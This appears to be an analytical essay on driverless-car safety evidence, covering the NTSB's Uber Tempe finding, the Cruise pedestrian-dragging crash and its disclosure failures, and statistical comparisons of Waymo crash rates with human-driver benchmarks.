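Uber relied on the operator to catch whatever the ADS got wrong. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down again 6 seconds before the crash, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

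The operator was breaking Uber's rules, but the NTSB also treated her behaviour as a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. She had completed the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode. The software and the operator were not independent safeguards, because people watch software less carefully as it becomes more reliable. If an operator looks down a third of the time and misses every hazard that arises while she does, she cuts the risk only by a factor of three.

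Uber had also removed a safeguard, the second person in each test car. Until the autumn of 2017, one person watched the road while the other took notes. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, partly so that it could run more cars. Each car had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the video. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

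### How the NTSB reached its finding

The NTSB makes organisations with relevant knowledge "parties" to an investigation. They help establish the facts, but the board alone decides the probable cause. The parties to the Tempe investigation were Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, two Volvo companies and the Arizona Department of Transportation. The board later criticised two of the four. The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to withhold evidence.

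Uber gave investigators the ADS data for the whole trip and a playback of the sensor recordings, which they used to build their timeline. They checked the car's movements against Volvo's separate recorders. The operator said she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its log showed no input from her. Police obtained streaming service records showing that her account had been playing a show for the entire trip. Four days after the crash, police drove the same car towards an officer who stood in Herzberg's place with a bicycle, and the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. A crash count contains none of this evidence. However, investigators depended on Uber for the ADS's internal data, because an outsider could not have reconstructed the changing classifications from the wreck.

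The board's three members voted unanimously that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal ...", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). The board also named three contributing factors at Uber: "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures", "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators" and a lack of adequate measures against complacency. It called them "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". The other two factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing".

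Arizona had asked almost nothing of companies testing self-driving cars. An order the governor issued 17 days before the crash required a written statement only from companies testing cars with nobody inside, so Uber, whose test cars had an operator on board, filed none. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the state's oversight committee met only twice, and that state officials told investigators they had collected no safety information from the companies.

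The wording puts the operator first, and a reader who stopped after the first sentence would take this for an ordinary distracted-driving crash. It mentions neither the discarded history nor the braking delay, though elsewhere in its findings the NTSB criticises the braking design and the failure to predict Herzberg's path. The board expected a system under development to fail, and it judged Uber mainly on whether other safeguards would protect people when that happened.

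### Safety management for hazards nobody listed

The NTSB uses "safety culture" to mean the shared values, attitudes and skills that shape how an organisation handles safety. It recommended that Uber finish building a safety management system, a four-part approach that aviation already uses.

| Part | Purpose | What the NTSB found at Uber before the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Sets out methods and responsibilities | No safety plan and no dedicated safety manager |
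| Risk management | Decides which new controls a risk calls for | Too few backups for the known limits of the ADS |
| Safety assurance | Checks that controls work and looks for new risks | Cameras in the cars, but rare checks of the video |
| Safety promotion | Trains staff and keeps them informed | No individual sign-off on the phone rule |

Such a system can reduce the danger from an unlisted hazard in two ways. First, it can include controls that work without anyone knowing what the hazard will be. A second operator, or a camera that sounds a chime when the operator looks away, protects against both jaywalkers and horse-drawn carts. Second, it gives people who notice a hazard a way to reach those who can act on it. After the crash, Uber put an independent department in charge of safety and let any employee report a concern and ask for testing to stop. If this had been in place earlier,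 an operator who noticed the automated driving system handling jaywalkers badly could have reported it.

Showing how well this works is much harder. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* claims that a safety management system would have addressed all the safety issues in Uber's testing, but one crash cannot establish that, and the board does not compare companies with and without such systems. Parts of its case against Uber's culture also have little to do with Herzberg's death. For example, it cites drug tests that Uber failed to carry out, but it found that operator impairment played no part in the crash. Uber's use of a single operator and its failure to monitor the cameras are better evidence, because each removed a chance to prevent the crash.

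### The recommendations in 2026

The NTSB made six recommendations, four of which remain open. Its page *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, last updated in April 2026, gives their status.

| Addressed to | Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment from every company that tests an ADS on public roads | Open, unacceptable response |
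| NHTSA | Evaluate these assessments, including how companies keep operators attentive | Open, unacceptable response |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators | Open, awaiting response |
| Arizona | Have experts review applications before granting a permit | Open, awaiting response |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and urge them to adopt both measures | Closed December 2020 |
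| Uber's Advanced Technologies Group | Complete a safety management system | Closed April 2024 |

Uber made the most changes. It resumed testing in December 2018 with two operators in each car, Volvo's emergency braking switched on and a top speed of 25 mph. It expected the full safety management system to take four to five years. Aurora, the driverless-vehicle company that later took over the group, reports that the NTSB closed the recommendation with the rare rating "Exceeds Recommended Action". (Aurora said so while Robert Sumwalt was still the board's chairman, which is hard to square with the NTSB's closing date of 2024.)

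Some states acted as well. Pennsylvania published testing guidance in July 2018, before the NTSB had made any recommendations. State officials told investigators that the crash had significantly influenced the guidance, which calls for a second operator or extra training for tests above 25 mph. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but when the NTSB finished its report, other companies could still test there in the same way Uber had.

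Federal safety self-assessments were voluntary in 2019, and only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. NHTSA has since proposed a national programme with applications and independent assessments, but its *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2024) describes the programme as voluntary, so a company like Uber could have stayed out. The NTSB is now investigating Waymo with the same method it used for the Uber crash. Companies can still test on public roads without a federal requirement to manage the risk, as Uber did in 2018.

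## The Cruise pedestrian crash in San Francisco, 2023

In 2023 Cruise, a taxi company controlled by General Motors, published a comparison in which its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human drivers. Days later, one of its cars ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October, three weeks after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Unlike Arizona in 2018, California required a permit for driverless cars and could take it away.

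Most of the public evidence comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides, with much of Exponent's analysis blacked out. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and Quinn Emanuel interviewed no regulators. Stanford CIS (2024), a research centre on internet law, says Exponent has a reputation for working with defendants. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the two reports into one timeline and advised readers to assume that both show Cruise in the best possible light.

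### From the crosswalk to the second stop

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light at 5th and Market Streets, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. After the light turned green, a woman began crossing the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking, throwing her into the Cruise car's path, and then fled.

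| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The ADS sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | 18.6 | The Cruise car hits her |
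| 1.78 | 0 | It stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | Rising to 7.7 | It moves off again, dragging her |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good |

The ADS tracked the woman and the Nissan accurately until they collided. Almost two seconds before the collision, it was predicting intersecting paths for them, but it used those predictions only to check whether either would get in the Cruise car's way. It had no step for considering that they might hit each other. After the Nissan hit her, the ADS tracked her only intermittently. It finally braked because it detected something in the lane, but it did not connect this object with the pedestrian it had been tracking for more than half a minute.

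### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated where the impact had occurred and how severe it was, then chose how to stop. The car could make an emergency stop or, for less severe collisions, an "outermost lane stop", pulling over to the edge of the road to keep clear of traffic. Engineers call the intended result a minimal risk condition, a stable stop for a car that should not continue its trip.

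Exponent traced the second movement to two errors. The software located the impact by looking up where it had last tracked the object the car hit. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidars, which measure distance with laser pulses, could detect only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact and directed the car to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane and should have stayed where it was, but its digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane. The car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

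On a fault tree, an AND gate would join these two errors, because the car would probably have stayed still if either the impact location or the map had been right. Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault that could have contributed, so the crash is a good example of the functional insufficiencies that ISO 21448 covers. The wrong impact location affected the decision to pull over, but the failure to classify the woman as a pedestrian did not, because Cruise had designed the software to treat anything other than a vehicle as a possible person after a collision.

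A safeguard against mechanical problems ended the dragging. Because the woman was trapped, the left rear wheel turned differently from the others, and the software stopped the car when it detected the mismatch. Otherwise the car could have continued for up to 100 feet. The safeguard worked on a hazard nobody had designed it for because it could detect abnormal motion without identifying the cause.

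### Koopman's analysis of the crash

Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid the woman even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This seems inconsistent with its own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented any contact, since the Nissan had hit her two seconds before that point. Koopman uses the calculation to argue that the car could have stopped in time. Exponent is more convincing when it argues that a human driver would probably have hit her too, since people typically need 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. But companies that build driverless cars often cite fast reactions as a reason to trust them, and the car did not use that advantage here.

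Koopman also objects to how the car approached the crosswalk. The car more than doubled its speed while the woman was walking through its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down, and a slower car would have had more time to respond to whatever happened next.

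Koopman's strongest criticism is that the car should have waited for Cruise's remote assistance staff before moving a second time. The staff, who were in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already dragging the woman. Cruise had a reason to keep its cars from waiting, since people had criticised it heavily for stranded cars that blocked traffic and emergency crews. But after a collision with something that may be a person, an unnecessary wait that blocks a lane for a few minutes is better than a movement that could maim someone under the car.

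Koopman believes that Cruise removed the human safety drivers from its cars too early. A safety driver can miss a hazard ahead, as the operator in Tempe did, but in the Cruise crash even a distracted one would have felt the car run over something. Exponent accepts that an alert driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

Some Cruise employees thought it unreasonable to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a crash, and used the phrase "insane hypothetical". Nobody could have been expected to list that exact sequence, in which a woman tumbled over the roof of one car and landed in front of another. But an engineer who asked where a person might be after the car hit them would have thought of the space underneath it, without imagining the Nissan.

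### What Cruise's crash-rate comparison could not detect

Cruise had tried to build a better human benchmark than the national average. *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human driver benchmarks* (2023), from the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI), explains that national data include only police-reported crashes and do not suit dense city driving. UMTRI, Virginia Tech and GM therefore collected data on 5.6 million miles driven by human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, leaving out some faster roads to match the conditions in which Cruise's cars first operated. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* presents this research as the basis for judging the company's first million driverless miles.

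According to PR Newswire's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*, Cruise estimated that its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ridehail drivers, 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury, and 94% fewer in which they were the primary contributor. In an earlier post, Cruise had put the human rate at more than one collision per 20,000 miles, or over 50 per million miles. A fleet with 65% fewer collisions would have had roughly 20 per million miles.

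Matching the city and type of driving made this comparison fairer, but a million miles was far too few to reveal the pullover defect. Cruise estimated, in a recall statement carried by Autonomous Vehicle International, that without a repair its cars would have another such crash once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, the chance of seeing none in a million miles is between e^(−0.1) and e^(−0.01), or 90% to 99%.

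One such crash would also have barely changed the results. It would have added one to a count of about 20 collisions, but it would not have counted among those in which Cruise's car was the primary contributor, because the Nissan's driver had started it. Nothing the car did after the impact would have changed either count.

Cruise's estimate may be too optimistic. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles by the time of the crash. One such crash in that distance is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one per million miles to one per 200 million, so the road record can't confirm or refute the estimate.

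On the afternoon after the crash, engineering and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided against it because of the cars' overall driving and safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". But they could not tell from that record how soon another car would do the same thing, and every car in the fleet ran software with the same weakness.

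### The DMV's two findings

California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) rests on two grounds, the first of which is safety. Because the car had pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it, the DMV concluded that Cruise's vehicles "may lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner" in incidents involving pedestrians. It treated one car's behaviour as evidence about the whole fleet, which is reasonable when the cars share their software. The DMV did not blame the car for the first impact or compare Cruise's crash rate with that of human drivers.

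The second ground is that Cruise misrepresented safety information. The DMV stated that at a meeting on 3 October, Cruise showed footage that ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the second movement from another government agency and received the full footage ten days after the meeting.

Cruise's employees maintained that they had played the full 45-second video. Quinn Emanuel could not be certain which video the DMV saw, but thought it likely that Cruise had played or tried to play the full one over a faulty internet connection. Even if it did, nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meeting, and notes from a session that morning to prepare for NHTSA record a senior lawyer's view that it was the "biggest issue candidly". Cruise also left the dragging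 out of its first two written reports to NHTSA and kept telling journalists that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact.

Some evidence suggests that Cruise did not plan to hide the dragging. It sent NHTSA the full video within hours of their meeting. It also discussed the dragging with San Francisco's police and fire departments, after officials had seen the video and asked about it. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators.

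Whatever Cruise intended, the DMV could not assess the defect without knowing about it. If the other agency had not told the DMV, it would have had a record only of a human driver hitting a pedestrian and a driverless car braking hard. A regulator can check very little of what happens in a company's fleet, so an omission this serious also gives it reason to doubt the evidence it cannot check, including the collision counts used to calculate a good average.

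Koopman argues that the failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash itself, was probably the main reason Cruise had to shut down. The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, but did not say which of the two weighed more in its decision. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. To get the permits back, Cruise had to explain the cause of the crash, show how it had tested any changes, and explain why it had not shared complete data at the start.

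### The recall, the penalties and GM's exit

Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled the software in 950 cars. The recall, dated 7 November, addressed a collision detection subsystem that could wrongly make a car pull over after a crash (NHTSA, 2023). Cruise updated its supervised test cars and promised to update the driverless ones before they returned to service. Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024).

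The government penalties followed in 2024:

| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC, June | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA, September | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Department of Justice, November | $500,000 criminal fine | A false report intended to influence a federal investigation |

All three penalised Cruise for what it had told the authorities, not for how the car drove. In its deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted submitting the false report. That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's earlier conclusion about intent.

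The fines were small compared with the other costs. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) cites a press report that Cruise paid the injured woman more than $8 million. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, having spent more than $10 billion on the company. GM cited the time and money needed to expand the business and growing competition, so the crash cannot be treated as the only cause. But by then Cruise had lost more than a year while its competitors kept driving.

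### Whether the suspension cost lives

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made the best-known argument against this kind of delay in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND study. They compared allowing driverless cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all of the hundreds of futures they modelled, the early start saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. On this reasoning, a regulator that suspends a safer-than-average fleet because of one terrible crash allows more people to die in ordinary crashes.

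The safety benefit lost directly by keeping Cruise's own fleet off the road was small. Suppose the fleet would have driven a million miles a month, a figure invented for illustration. At the national rates RAND used in 2016, human driving over that distance would result in about 0.13 deaths and nine reported injuries a year, so even a perfect fleet would have saved only a fraction of a life. If the cars prevented 74% of the injuries, about seven fewer people would have been hurt. By Cruise's estimate, the same fleet with the defect still in place would have had, over the year, between 0.12 and 1.2 crashes like the one in October.

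By the same arithmetic, grounding the fleet for the five weeks between the crash and the recall would have led to less than one extra injury. This weakens Vogt and West's case for keeping the cars on the road and supports Koopman's view that Cruise should have stopped driving at once.

Kalra and Groves were mainly concerned with a longer delay that keeps a national fleet from growing and improving. Their comparison assumes the cars are safer, but Cruise had not shown that its cars caused fewer deaths. Even with no deaths in 5 million miles, their death rate could still have been 55 times the human one, by the 3/n rule. The early start also saves those lives only if the public keeps accepting the cars after they fail. Kalra and Groves recognised that people may tolerate fewer mistakes from machines than from human drivers, and a company that leaves the worst part of a crash out of its account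 makes them less tolerant still.

Their argument is stronger as an objection to keeping cars off the road after engineers have repaired the defect. Cruise had an update within five weeks. If safety had been the DMV's only concern, it could have checked the repair and considered letting the cars return. But much of the evidence that the repair worked would have had to come from Cruise.

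## Waymo's crash rates against human drivers

Cruise based its comparison on a million driverless miles, too few to measure serious injuries well. Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026 are enough, and they are the best evidence so far that a driverless fleet can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo publishes how many fewer crashes it had, regardless of fault, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Dividing each difference by the percentage reduction gives the approximate number of crashes expected of human drivers, and subtracting the difference from that number gives Waymo's.

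| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

The largest reduction is at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles against 404 expected at human crash rates, or 96% fewer. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end crashes (88 against 169). *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo's own researchers, found the same 96% reduction at intersections over the first 56.7 million miles, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. About four-fifths of today's miles were driven after that analysis, so the result has held over a large amount of new driving.

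### Building the human benchmark

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that NHTSA has required companies to file since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The order covers crashes on public roads in which the automation was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. NHTSA wanted the reports mainly to find defects, and at first it required one for any physical contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions a report about a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes with other vehicles or fixed objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

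Data on human drivers come from police records, which omit most collisions of that kind. Drivers report fewer than half of all crashes to the police, and about two-thirds of those with injuries. NHTSA narrowed the gap with an amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025. It set a minimum amount of property damage for the crashes companies must report, similar to the thresholds for police reports. As a result, total reported crashes before and after that date are not comparable. Companies still have to report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, so the amendment does not affect the outcomes in the table above.

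To make the comparison fair, Waymo's researchers limit the human data to crashes and miles of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where its cars operate. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes for both groups, so that the units match.

The researchers add an estimate of unreported injury crashes to the human drivers' total. Police hear about an estimated 68% of injury crashes nationally, so the researchers divide the recorded number by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. The researchers don't correct the human counts for serious-injury or airbag crashes, so those two comparisons probably understate Waymo's reductions slightly.

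The last step is to reweight the benchmark according to where the cars drive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 4.8, the rate those drivers would have if they divided their miles the same way. If the fleet has 3.5 crashes per million miles, its rate is 25% above the benchmark before reweighting and 27% below it afterward.

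### What three serious crashes can support

The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on very few events. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.8%, which implies 58 crashes for human drivers (55 / 0.948) and 3 for Waymo's cars.

An exact Poisson interval gives the range of long-run averages that are reasonably compatible with a count of three. At its upper end, μ, three or fewer crashes would have only a 2.5% chance:

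e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6) = 0.025, so μ ≈ 8.8.

If Waymo's true average were about 0.6 crashes, the lower end of the interval, the chance of three or more would be 2.5%. The interval from 0.6 to 8.8 is 85% to 99% below the 58 expected crashes, so chance is a very poor explanation for Waymo's advantage.

Three crashes are too few to show whether the cars are improving or how cities compare. The published rates imply that two of them happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the same mileage. A count of zero is therefore compatible, by the 3/n rule, with a rate about 1.6 times the human one.

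The interval also does not cover classification errors. A human crash counts as serious if the police record an incapacitating injury or a death. A Waymo crash must meet the same test, but Waymo requests the police report only when it has reported an alleged serious or fatal injury to NHTSA. If Waymo reports an injury as moderate and the police record it as incapacitating, the crash is left out of the count. Waymo also marks crashes as "unknown" while it waits for the police report, so the count may rise later without any new crash. Adding five crashes would bring the count to eight and lower the reduction to 86%.

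### The Insurance Institute's study

The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. Its researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger removed duplicates from 1,692 reports filed under NHTSA's order between July 2021 and December 2024, which left 977 incidents. They excluded those that were not crashes, did not happen on a public road, or happened while a human was driving. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported such a crash to the police. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they did not.

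They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and kept both groups. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Only Waymo had published enough mileage data to calculate a rate. Over about 50 million miles, its cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Expected at the local human rate | Difference |
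|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 131 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 38 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 21 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 4% more |

The Austin figure is almost meaningless because two crashes are compatible with a rate anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. The Phoenix figure may make Waymo look slightly safer than it is. Arizona's threshold for police reports was $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so the human crash count in Phoenix may include minor crashes that the researchers would have excluded for Waymo.

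The overall result depends on how the researchers judged the narratives. Counting only the 25 driverless Waymo crashes they were sure about would have given a reduction of 88%. They may also have excluded too many crashes. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes they judged not reportable. If that share applies to Waymo's driverless cars, police were involved in about 49 of those cars' excluded crashes, and counting all 49 would cut the reduction to 44%. This is a harsh test, because police can attend a crash without filing a report and may be more likely to attend when the car has no driver.

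The study is not fully independent of Waymo, which supplied the mileage data. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo's staff to write a checklist for such research, but they developed their own test of which crashes to count and their own human benchmark. Their paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but said that the federal data were not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

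### Why the two sets of figures differ

Much of the apparent gap between IIHS's 68% reduction and Waymo's 82% comes from comparing different outcomes. IIHS's main figure covers all police-reportable crashes, including those with only property damage. For injury crashes, the two reductions are almost the same, although the underlying crash rates differ greatly.

| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Through June 2026 | July 2021 to December 2024 |
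| Human driving | Same counties, reweighted to where Waymo drives | Whole urbanized areas |
| Unreported human crashes | Added to the human count | Similar crashes left out of Waymo's count |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |

Waymo counts every crash with an alleged injury and uses a national correction to raise the human rate so that the two are comparable. IIHS leaves the human rate unadjusted and relies on its researchers' judgment to exclude some Waymo crashes, such as those in which someone complained of pain but left the scene. Either adjustment could be inaccurate, so the agreement between the two results is better evidence than either result alone.

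The two benchmarks differ most in San Francisco. Without its correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes would be about 1.3 per million miles in Phoenix and 1.7 in Los Angeles, almost identical to IIHS's. In San Francisco it would be about 4.6, compared with IIHS's 1.3. IIHS's area includes Oakland and other nearby places, but Waymo drove mainly in the city itself during those years. City streets are more crowded and have more crashes per mile, so the 35% reduction probably understates how much better the cars did than humans on the same streets. The larger figure depends on Waymo's reweighting, but the company publishes the mileage and crash data by small map area so that others can repeat the calculation.

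### Objections to the comparison

NHTSA's order does not require companies to report mileage, so both studies relied on Waymo's own figures. But for its true injury-crash rate to equal the human one, Waymo would have to be reporting 5.6 times its true mileage, which would mean that its cars had driven only about 48 million miles.

Driverless and human-driven cars can also be compared without mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses the number of times a car is struck from behind as a substitute for miles, because that number depends largely on how much the car drives. When one human-driven car runs into the back of another, one strikes and one is struck, so the ratio for human drivers is one to one. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle 0.12 times for each time they were struck, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.23. Waymo's cars made up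 79% of the driverless crashes in the data. The comparison covers only rear-end crashes, and it would overstate the safety of driverless cars if they braked so abruptly that other drivers hit them more often.

Companies also write the crash narratives. Jang had an AI model classify these narratives and compared its answers with the separately recorded points of contact. The automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, according to the points of contact, but the model identified only 7 of them from the narratives. The IIHS researchers used the same kind of text to decide which vehicle struck the other. Their finding that Waymo's cars rear-end other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers may therefore be too favourable, and it is based on only two crashes.

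Another objection is that average human drivers are too low a standard, because they include people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect of its cars on the roads as they are now, and that nobody has the mileage data needed to calculate a local crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. That is a good answer to whether the cars reduce crashes, but it doesn't show that they drive as well as a careful person. If careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes (an invented figure), Waymo's rate would be 64% lower than theirs.

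Waymo's cars could also be compared with professional drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Crash rates for its human, supervised and driverless groups ranged from about 14 to 64 per million miles, far above any injury rate in the table. Most of those crashes must have been minor, and the comparison included only about a million driverless Waymo miles, so the study could not show whether Waymo's cars injure fewer people than professional drivers do.

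Neither study adjusts for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. This probably makes Waymo look worse, since crash rates are higher late at night and its taxis seem to do a larger share of their driving at night than human drivers do. In IIHS's data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. The difference could also mean that the taxis drive worse in the dark, and telling the two explanations apart would require mileage by hour.

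Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car on the road, but this seems to explain little of the difference. When researchers compared Waymo's insurance claims only with those for recent human-driven models, the reduction in injury claims was 90% instead of 92%.

Empty cars affect the comparison more. Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of IIHS's 64 crashes, while a human-driven car always has at least one person who could get hurt. Injuries were reported or possible in 6 of those 31 crashes and in 15 of the 33 with an occupied Waymo. If injuries had been as common in all 64 crashes as in those with an occupied Waymo, the number of crashes with reported or possible injuries would have risen from 21 to about 29. Raising Waymo's injury rate in proportion would lower IIHS's 81% reduction to about 74%.

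Jang found a larger effect on crash severity. Among crashes above a set level of severity, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, against 66% for human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo's best reply is that its airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that crashes with a deployed airbag are also down by 82%. Empty cars therefore make the injury figures look better but cannot explain the low crash rate.

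### How Waymo classifies deaths

Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, so any crash with a death confirmed by a police report is among the three in the first table. A crash counts if anyone involved died, including people outside the Waymo, regardless of who caused it. In January 2025, a Tesla hit an empty, stationary Waymo in San Francisco. That crash meets the definition and is probably one of the two San Francisco crashes in the count. It would not have counted if the Waymo had been legally parked, because police data treat parked vehicles as fixed objects.

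IIHS researchers found no fatal crashes involving any company's automated cars in reports up to the end of 2024. This is very weak evidence about Waymo's fatal crash rate. Even at the human rate in their data, Waymo's cars would be expected to have about 1.1 fatal crashes over their 50 million miles, with a one in three chance of having none.

At the same rate, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's rate would be significantly lower than the human rate at the usual 95% level if its cars had been in only one, but not if they had been in two. The estimate of six is also rough, because IIHS's data don't cover Atlanta or any driving after 2024. Waymo plans to publish a separate result on deaths.

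Waymo cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software replaced one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about familiar causes such as speeding, but crashes between human drivers do not include new kinds of failure that the software itself might cause, such as when a Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it.

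### Freeways and violations without a crash

Neither benchmark includes freeways. IIHS found that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways and interstates, and it excluded them because Waymo's driverless cars did not use those roads during the study period. Waymo has since begun driving on freeways but says it has too few miles there for a statistical comparison. To prepare for one, its researchers calculated separate human crash rates for freeways and surface streets in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025). For now, Waymo's 82% reduction applies only to surface streets, where speeds are lower.

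Crash rates also leave out traffic violations that don't end in a crash. If a Waymo car illegally passes a stopped school bus while children are crossing but hits no one, the trip still adds to the company's mileage, so its published crash rate falls very slightly.

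## Waymo's school-bus and freeway failures, 2025 to 2026

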